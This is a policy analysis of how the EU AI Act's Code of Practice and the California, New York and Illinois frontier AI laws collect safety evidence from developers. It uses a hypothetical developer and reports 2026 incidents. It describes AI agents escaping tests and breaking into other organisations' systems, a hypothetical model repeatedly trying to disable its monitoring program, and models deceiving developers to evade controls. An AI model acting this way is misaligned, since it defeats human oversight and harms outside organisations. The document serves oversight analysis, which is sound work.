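The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which supplies it in a chapter on safety and security by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The Commission published the chapter in July 2025.

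A signatory sends the AI Office a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses risks, what level of risk it accepts and who is responsible. The company also sends a Model Report for each model, which explains why it considers the risks acceptable and gives the evidence.

| What the signatory sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Safety framework and any update | Five business days after internal approval |
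| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | Five business days after internal approval |
| Routine update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm |
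| Progress reports on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| Final incident report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, so the AI Office should have the framework about a week before release. The company can submit the Model Report as late as release day. Unlike the FDA with a new medical device, the AI Office does not have to clear the model, and it has no guaranteed time to read the report before the public starts using the model.

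A company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for accepting the risks and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The interim report does not have to contain the test results. For about the first three weeks after release, the AI Office could therefore have Calder's conclusion and most of its argument without the evidence.

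The company partly controls when it updates its report. If Calder adds a tool that materially changes what its model can do, it must finish the updated report before releasing the change. If someone outside Calder discovers a new way to misuse the model, Calder only has to complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time". It must send the update within five days of its managers approving it. Calder can skip a six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is no more dangerous than a model already shown to be safe.

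Companies must give the AI Office both documents without redactions, but they may remove material from a Model Report where national security law requires it. A US developer that tests its model with classified information about nuclear weapons might have to cut the results, which could be among the most important in the report. Incident reports have a separate exception for material that other EU law protects.

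A full Model Report is sensitive because it describes every security measure that protects the model. A thief who copied Calder's report from a government server would learn how Calder guards its weights. The Code allows signatories to use a secure channel that the AI Office specifies, and the Act requires officials to protect confidential information.

The wording does not make entirely clear who holds the report. Signatories commit to "reporting to the AI Office", but the measure on delivery requires them to provide "access", for example through a public link. The report becomes submitted evidence if officials can download it, but Calder still holds the only copy if they can only read it on Calder's portal. Every update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes, but an official without the earlier version could not check that explanation.

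### One dangerous-capability test

Calder claims in its safety case that its model cannot help a novice attack a power grid. Suppose that in one test behind this claim, Calder gives the model 200 tasks in a simulated control network, such as getting past a login or switching off a substation. Calder runs each task ten times, and the model succeeds in 60 of the 2,000 attempts, or 3 percent.

The Model Report must give the result, explain the tasks and scoring, and compare the score with those of human testers and other versions of the model. It must also describe elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do, for instance by giving it better tools or using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Calder could get a reassuringly low score of 3 percent by putting little effort into elicitation, so the report must describe the staff time and other resources available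 to the testers.

Calder must then estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also list the foreseeable conditions in which the argument would no longer hold. For the grid test, one condition might be the release of a public tool that helps models operate industrial equipment. If such a tool appeared, the AI Office could point to that condition and ask for a new assessment.

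The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the model succeeds 3 percent of the time, all five samples have an 86 percent chance of showing failures. Samwald and colleagues add two safeguards. Calder must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. This should bring in some of the 60 successes, although Calder decides which transcripts qualify. The AI Office can also ask for more random samples, and 100 would give it about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

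Calder also draws the samples. The measure on Model Reports contains no method for checking that the draw was random.

The other 1,995 or so transcripts stay in Calder's logs, with the scoring software and the records of trial runs. Measure 10.1 requires Calder to keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and their results, along with descriptions of the model's architecture, its place in larger systems and its safeguards, for at least ten years after release and to provide them on request. But the measure sets no period for keeping the transcripts themselves. If Calder deleted the transcripts after two years, officials could still read that the model had succeeded 3 percent of the time, but nobody could check the scoring.

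Calder must also keep track of its processes and key decisions, such as who judged 3 percent to be acceptable. It does not have to keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. That saves work, but an official would have trouble telling a record made at the time of a decision from an explanation written later for the AI Office.

The Code partly addresses the problem of Calder's nine unreported tests. The Model Report must contain all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, but Calder decides which results are relevant. The description that Calder retains must cover every evaluation it conducted under the Code's safety chapter. An official who suspected a gap could request this description and compare it with the report, but she might still miss a test that Calder had left out of both.

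Calder must attach any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, or justify not using such evaluators. It may also arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly how much access and time they had, which would make it harder for Calder to exaggerate either.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. In its published summary, Calder might state that the model performed poorly on simulated grid attacks without giving the 3 percent figure.

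Calder does not need a Model Report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when a model goes on the market. Calder's framework must still account for such models. Some US state laws also require developers to send regulators summaries of the risks from internal use.

### Companies outside the Code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties as a signatory, including evaluating its models and reporting serious incidents. It does not have to file a Model Report in the Code's format or by the Code's deadlines, but Articles 53 and 55 require it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

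In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that a company that has not signed the Code compare its own measures with the Code and explain any gaps. The Commission also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. The AI Office could therefore obtain much the same evidence from a non-signatory, but might have to ask for each part and wait.

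Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office can question a signatory even if its reports are complete and on time.

### Powers to request information, test models and impose fines

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before then, it depended largely on cooperation. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, had said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August.

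Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that a provider must keep and for any other information it needs to check compliance. That other information could include Calder's 2,000 transcripts, if they still exist. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the Commission wants, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a structured discussion with the company first, and could use it to find out which records exist.

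Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code. For the grid test, its experts could rerun the 200 tasks with stronger elicitation and see whether the success rate stayed near 3 percent.

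If the evidence shows a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include refusing access to a model and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, if the provider did so intentionally or negligently. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for an incomplete answer. By comparison, Cruise paid about $2.1 million for omitting the dragging from its crash reports.

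*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The Code requires signatories to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years. After that, a company could lawfully discard them while the Commission could still fine it. An early request for the records would reduce that risk.

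The draft would also let model providers see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This would protect other companies' secrets but make it harder for a provider's engineers to correct a technical mistake in the case against the company.

### Requests since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead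 to formal investigations, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

The Commission did not at first name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those it had asked for information.

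News reports differ on whether the companies had to answer. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), called the requests to the Chinese companies binding. But Mätzler says the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Only a formal decision compels an answer. The Commission makes a similar distinction for AI, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Article 91, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to supply the information requested, with no exception for simple requests.

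No company has tested the point. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that all the companies replied and that the AI Office was analysing their answers by November.

The August questions covered model security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. A Model Report must cover the first two, so a signatory that had filed a full report should already have answered many of the questions. The Commission may have found that the reports lacked detail, or it may have wanted comparable answers from companies that had not signed the Code.

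It also wanted more information about incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. At the end of July, EU officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public found out, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Both companies later supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

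On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have the whole picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. This may be consistent with what officials said in July, because by November more incidents had come to light and more companies were involved.

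She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Code's reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cyberattack, start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that monitors its agents poorly could therefore learn of an attack months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

The November questions asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Code lists nearly the same subject, whether people can still follow a model's written reasoning, as an example of what belongs in a Model Report. If the Commission had to ask, it either had not received this information or did not find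 it sufficient.

The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

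The official's argument has some force, since a test that reaches another company's live servers looks much like a test in real-world conditions. But the exception for such tests may have been meant for planned trials, and an escape is an accident. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, so the AI Office has good reason to expect reports from them. Signing the Code does not settle whether the Commission could fine a company for withholding a report, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

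By mid-October the Commission had not found any company in breach or imposed a penalty.

### Objections to the reporting duties

Companies objected to the reporting duties while the Code was still a draft. After the third draft appeared in March 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the draft's transparency requirements threatened trade secrets and that its external risk assessments were burdensome. Google signed the final text but repeated the concern about trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

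The objection that reporting exposes companies' secrets is weak for test results, which the AI Office must keep confidential and which companies can largely omit from their public summaries. It is stronger for other parts of the Model Report, where signatories must describe in general terms their plans for developing the model over the next six months and report new techniques that substantially improve what models can do. Both would be very valuable to a competitor. The AI Office has reason to ask for this information, because a new training technique can make earlier safety tests obsolete, but it must also protect the information from theft.

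Civil-society groups thought the final text required too little. The Future Society, a policy research organisation, complained in July 2025 that the AI Office would receive crucial information only after a model was on the market. In November 2026 it signed an open letter to EU leaders with two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power.

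That description fits the Model Report. Calder designs the grid test, runs it, scores it, chooses the samples and writes up the result. The Commission can check each step under Articles 91 and 92, but the Code does not require it to do so for any particular model.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter gave some of their reasons in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cited difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints but did not say which ones affected the reporting deadlines. One constraint is that the Act does not require a company to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and it would have been odd to create a licensing system through a voluntary code.

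The drafters also assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. That partly answers the complaint about burden, because a company that can afford to train one of the world's most capable models can afford to write a detailed report on it. Smaller companies may file less detailed reports. But the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

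They also doubted the AI Office's capacity and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. Agence Europe counted 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety in 2026. If 15 companies each had two leading models and updated their reports every six months, those 40 people would receive about 60 Model Reports a year, as well as incident reports and answers to their questions. The staff could read the reports, but they would have to choose carefully which tests to rerun.

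The drafters also recommended a dedicated channel where whistleblowers could choose to stay anonymous. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since launched one. If Calder left a test out of both its Model Report and its retained records, the AI Office may learn of it only from an employee who remembers running it.

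## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Filings in California, New York and Illinois cover the risks of models that a large developer uses only internally, which the EU's Model Reports do not. But the developer only has to file a summary, and none of the three laws gives officials an explicit right to read the full assessment. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and the first version of New York's law would both have given the state access to more of a company's records.

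The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most duties to publish or file safety evidence apply only to large developers. The examples below assume that Calder is one.

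The evidence concerns catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under the laws, the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

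### SB 1047 and the right to see full documents

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and keep the full one for as long as the model was available plus five years. They would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The state's Attorney General could have requested the full protocol and the unredacted audit reports.

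Under this bill, the most sensitive documents would have been audit-only evidence that a named official was entitled to read. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and took too little account of how people used them, so the veto does not show that he opposed its rules about records.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish, file and keep

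Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, decides on releases and protects its unreleased weights. When it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must also publish a transparency report, which can appear on the day of release. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and explains how far outside evaluators were involved.

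The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the full text of their safety protocols and let the Attorney General read it. SB 53 also requires developers to keep the full text of their frameworks, but doesn't give the Attorney General a right to read it. The Attorney General might still obtain an unredacted framework through general investigative powers or in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to investigate.

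The duty to keep records is also limited to what the developer redacted from a published document. Suppose Calder publishes a summary stating that its model did poorly on simulated grid attacks, and redacts nothing. SB 53 does not require it to keep the 2,000 transcripts behind that statement, or even the test description that the EU's Code would require.

SB 53 does not list failure to keep an unredacted original among the violations that carry a civil penalty. The state could argue that a redacted document is not "compliant" if the developer has not kept the original, but a court would have to accept that reading.

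### Summaries of risk from internal use

A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. SB 53 also requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are the only safety evidence that a developer must routinely file with California. They are due every three months, but the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling OES in writing, without the agency's consent.

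The act does not define a summary or list what one must contain. Suppose Calder uses an unreleased model to write code for its own research, and its staff write a 60-page assessment of whether the model could escape their control. In 1,200 trials, the model tried four times to switch off a monitoring program. Calder's two-page summary could truthfully report that this happened in fewer than 1 percent of trials and that the company considers the risk low. An official reading the summary would not learn that all four attempts came in the 40 longest trials, where the rate was one in ten. She also might not learn how hard the testers had tried to provoke the behaviour, or whether anyone at Calder disagreed with the conclusion.

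Calder would not have to tell her that anything was missing, because the rule requiring developers to describe their redactions applies to published documents, and this summary is confidential.

SB 53 limits how selective a summary can be by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the person who wrote Calder's summary knew as little as the paralegal who drafted Cruise's crash report, the state's case could depend on whether the court considered the writer's knowledge or the company's.

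The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and OES must limit access to staff who need to see them. From 2027 OES will publish an annual report with anonymised information about serious incidents, but the act does not require anything similar for the summaries.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report to OES can be very short. It gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use.

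Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Calder's four failed attempts would therefore probably not need an incident report, and OES would know about them only from the summary.

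### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the original text. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced nearly all of that text with a new version, which applies from 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026).

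| Subject | First text | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a redacted protocol and send the redacted copy to two state offices | Publish a framework, with redactions |
| State access to the full plan | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No stated right |
| Keeping the full plan | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years for redacted information |
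| Test records | Keep for the same period, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | No stated duty |
| Risk from internal use | No separate filing | Summary every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | Within 72 hours, mostly after actual harm |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent |
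| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The lost duty to keep test records matters most for checking a developer's claims. For the grid test, Calder would have had to record the tasks, the tools it gave the model and the results, so that another laboratory could repeat the test. The first text did not expressly let officials demand these records, since their right of access covered only the protocol, but the records would have existed if a court or an investigator later wanted them.

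The amendments also changed incident reporting substantially. Under the original text, a developer had to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If Calder's model broke out of a test and probed another company's servers without hurting anyone, Calder would probably have had to report it. Under the amended law, it probably would not, unless the model had deceived Calder in the way the definition describes.

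When Hochul signed the first text, she wrote in a memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment addressed this criticism by following California's law closely. The criticism is fair for a term like "unreasonable risk", but it is harder to apply to the clause on test records, which was among the more specific parts of the bill.

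The amended law is stricter than California's in some respects. A developer that wants to send its summaries on a different schedule needs the state's agreement. The office that administers the act can also make rules, and may consider requiring developers to send in their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. It could use this power to ask for test details. It is less clear that a power over "reporting or publication requirements" would let the office order Calder to keep records it never reports.

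The New York State Senate's text of the amendment exempts from public-records requests any report on internal-use risk made under section 1421, but the duty to send these summaries is in section 1422. The drafters may have followed California's act too closely, since it places that duty in its section on transparency. A court would probably apply the exemption as lawmakers intended, but someone who wanted to read Calder's summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

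Some legal commentary describes rules that no longer exist. For example, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says developers must document their tests and show the state an unredacted protocol on request. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, covers the final version of the act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

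### Registration in New York

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal and will receive incident reports and summaries through it.

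To register, a developer files a disclosure statement with its names, addresses and main owners, and three people whom officials can contact. The statement contains no safety evidence, but a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing it. DIGIT must publish a list of developers that have filed, so after the deadline anyone will be able to check whether a company is missing.

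The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state can act against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. The act provides for a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, on top of any other penalty. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large under the act.

The first summaries will follow in the spring. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, they are due to the Department of Financial Services within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If Calder finished an assessment on 2 January 2027, its summary would be due on 30 April, almost four months later, and the model could be running Calder's research throughout that time.

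New York is still hiring people to oversee AI developers. DIGIT, the state's AI oversight office, got its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The RAISE Act gives the centre no right to see companies' records, so it may have to rely on published documents and whatever developers agree to share.

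### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in stages. Large developers must register from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and undergo annual audits start a year later.

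The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer's choice does not need state approval, and the act does not prevent a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive files on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. These conditions resemble those of an NRC audit, but unlike NRC staff, the Illinois auditor has no power to ask the developer to file a document with the state.

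The audit tests compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries, not whether the model is safe. It can still reveal a good deal, because the act requires Calder to follow its own framework and forbids misleading statements. If Calder had committed in its framework to publishing the result of every test, an auditor could compare the published summary with the logs and find the nine unreported tests. Without that commitment, she might have nothing to object to.

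The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations with the reasons for them
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest

It need not list the individual documents, so a later auditor might not know which logs her predecessor had read.

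Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The state can also ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply, so this appears to add almost nothing to the copy officials already have. DLA Piper (2026) likewise finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. Lawmakers seem to have expected the state might sometimes obtain one, because the act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public-records requests. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General read the full report.

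California took up auditing again in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to designate private bodies to certify AI models. AB 1405 began as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for people to be able to report auditors' misconduct. A certifier could read evidence that OES never sees, and a public register could help Calder's critics learn whether its auditor had a history of complaints. Neither plan alone would give state officials a right to inspect Calder's files.

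### One internal risk assessment in three states

Suppose Calder completes its 60-page assessment of the coding model in February 2027. The full document stays with Calder in all three states, and none of the laws specifies how long Calder must keep it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summary | OES | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
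| Normal schedule | Every three months | Every three months, within 30 days of the quarter's end | Every three months |
| Changing the schedule | Calder decides and gives written notice | Calder asks and DIGIT must agree | Calder proposes and the agency apparently must agree |
| Explicit state right to the full assessment | None | None | None |
| Required outside check | None under SB 53 | None | Annual audit from 2028 |
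| Public access to the summary | Exempt | Exempt, despite the faulty cross-reference | Exempt |
| Express power to share the summary with other governments | None | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty for not sending it | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

From 2028, the Illinois auditor could read all 60 pages to check whether Calder's summary was misleading. She might notice that all four attempts to switch off the monitor came in the longest trials. But if she still decided the summary was fair, her report would not have to mention them.

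A federal law could change which agencies receive reports of serious incidents. Each state can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. In California, OES might then receive no reports, because the federal rule need not require developers to report to the state. New York would still require developers to send DIGIT a copy of any incident report they sent to federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal law that also required independent audits. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", as a sign that such audits are under consideration elsewhere.

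### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. In an early dispute over this rule, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

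OpenAI denied breaking the law. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were meant for models that combined this level of cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It did not believe its tests had shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The first part of the dispute is about the wording of OpenAI's framework, which anyone can read and judge. Because OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, there is a good case for reading it against the company. But OpenAI can also remove the ambiguity, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

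The second part is about facts, and outsiders depend on the developer for most of them. Someone who doubted OpenAI's conclusion would want to know which tests it had run, how long the tasks were and how often the model had finished them. The Midas Project had no right to demand this information, and only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could at least have read OpenAI's full safety protocol before deciding whether to sue.

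### Are summaries enough?

One argument for submitting summaries rather than full assessments is security. When the California Legislature exempted the summaries from public-records requests, it found that disclosing them could threaten public safety. A full assessment would contain more of this sensitive material, such as exactly how a model evaded its monitor, and a state emergency agency may not be well equipped to protect it from foreign intelligence services.

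This is a sound reason to leave the most sensitive pages with Calder, but a weaker one for leaving the rest of the assessment there, because the public-records exemption already prevents a competitor from requesting it. It also does not justify denying officials the right to read the document at Calder's offices without taking a copy.

Another reason to keep filings short is that an office that has only just begun hiring could not review thousands of pages every quarter. The legislatures might also reasonably have wanted to avoid a burdensome system for a fast-changing technology. But a right to request a document requires no storage by the state and little work by the company until someone uses it.

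A right of access depends on officials knowing what to ask for, as the Cruise case showed. Summaries help because officials can learn from them that an assessment exists. New York's first text gave the state a right of access but no summaries, and the amended law replaced that right with summaries. With both, an official could read Calder's summary and then ask for the 40 longest trials, and would be in a much better position than under either version.

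Employees are a partial substitute. California and Illinois protect staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation or a specific danger to the public, and require large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who knew about the 40 trials could tell the Attorney General that the summary was misleading. However, few people may know enough to do this, and those who report take a personal risk even with legal protection.

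Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as a shift from developers' reports about themselves to independent verification. That fairly describes the auditor's work, but the state receives the auditor's conclusions with the developer's redactions, and officials who doubt those conclusions have no explicit right to see the evidence behind them. The audit is still more than a voluntary outside review, because Calder cannot decline it or keep the whole result private.

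The states could also learn more by comparing what they already receive. Calder must summarise the same assessment for three agencies, and nothing requires the three summaries to match. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

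New York's act allows DIGIT to send summaries of internal-use risk to other governments. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. New York could therefore send California its copy of Calder's summary and ask whether it matched California's, but OES would have no express power to send California's copy to New York.

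## Incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 and the access given to outside reviewers

In 2026, AI agents at several laboratories entered other organisations' computer systems without permission while their developers were training or testing them. The developers' own logs were the fullest records of what the agents did. A victim that had not noticed the intrusion relied on the developer to search those logs and report what it found.

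### When developers found the incidents and whom they told

A dash in the table marks a date that remains unconfirmed.

| Event | Developer found it | Affected party or government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models, from April | — | EU officials, before the public | 30 July |
| Event at Google, May | — | — | September |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
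| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already detected it | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

The gap was shortest in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) then published a notice about the incident on 21 July.

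Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

Outsiders can rarely check when a developer first noticed an incident. That weakens any reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of it, as the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice do. To enforce such a deadline, an official would need the company's internal alerts and messages as well as its report.

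### The Medicare portal

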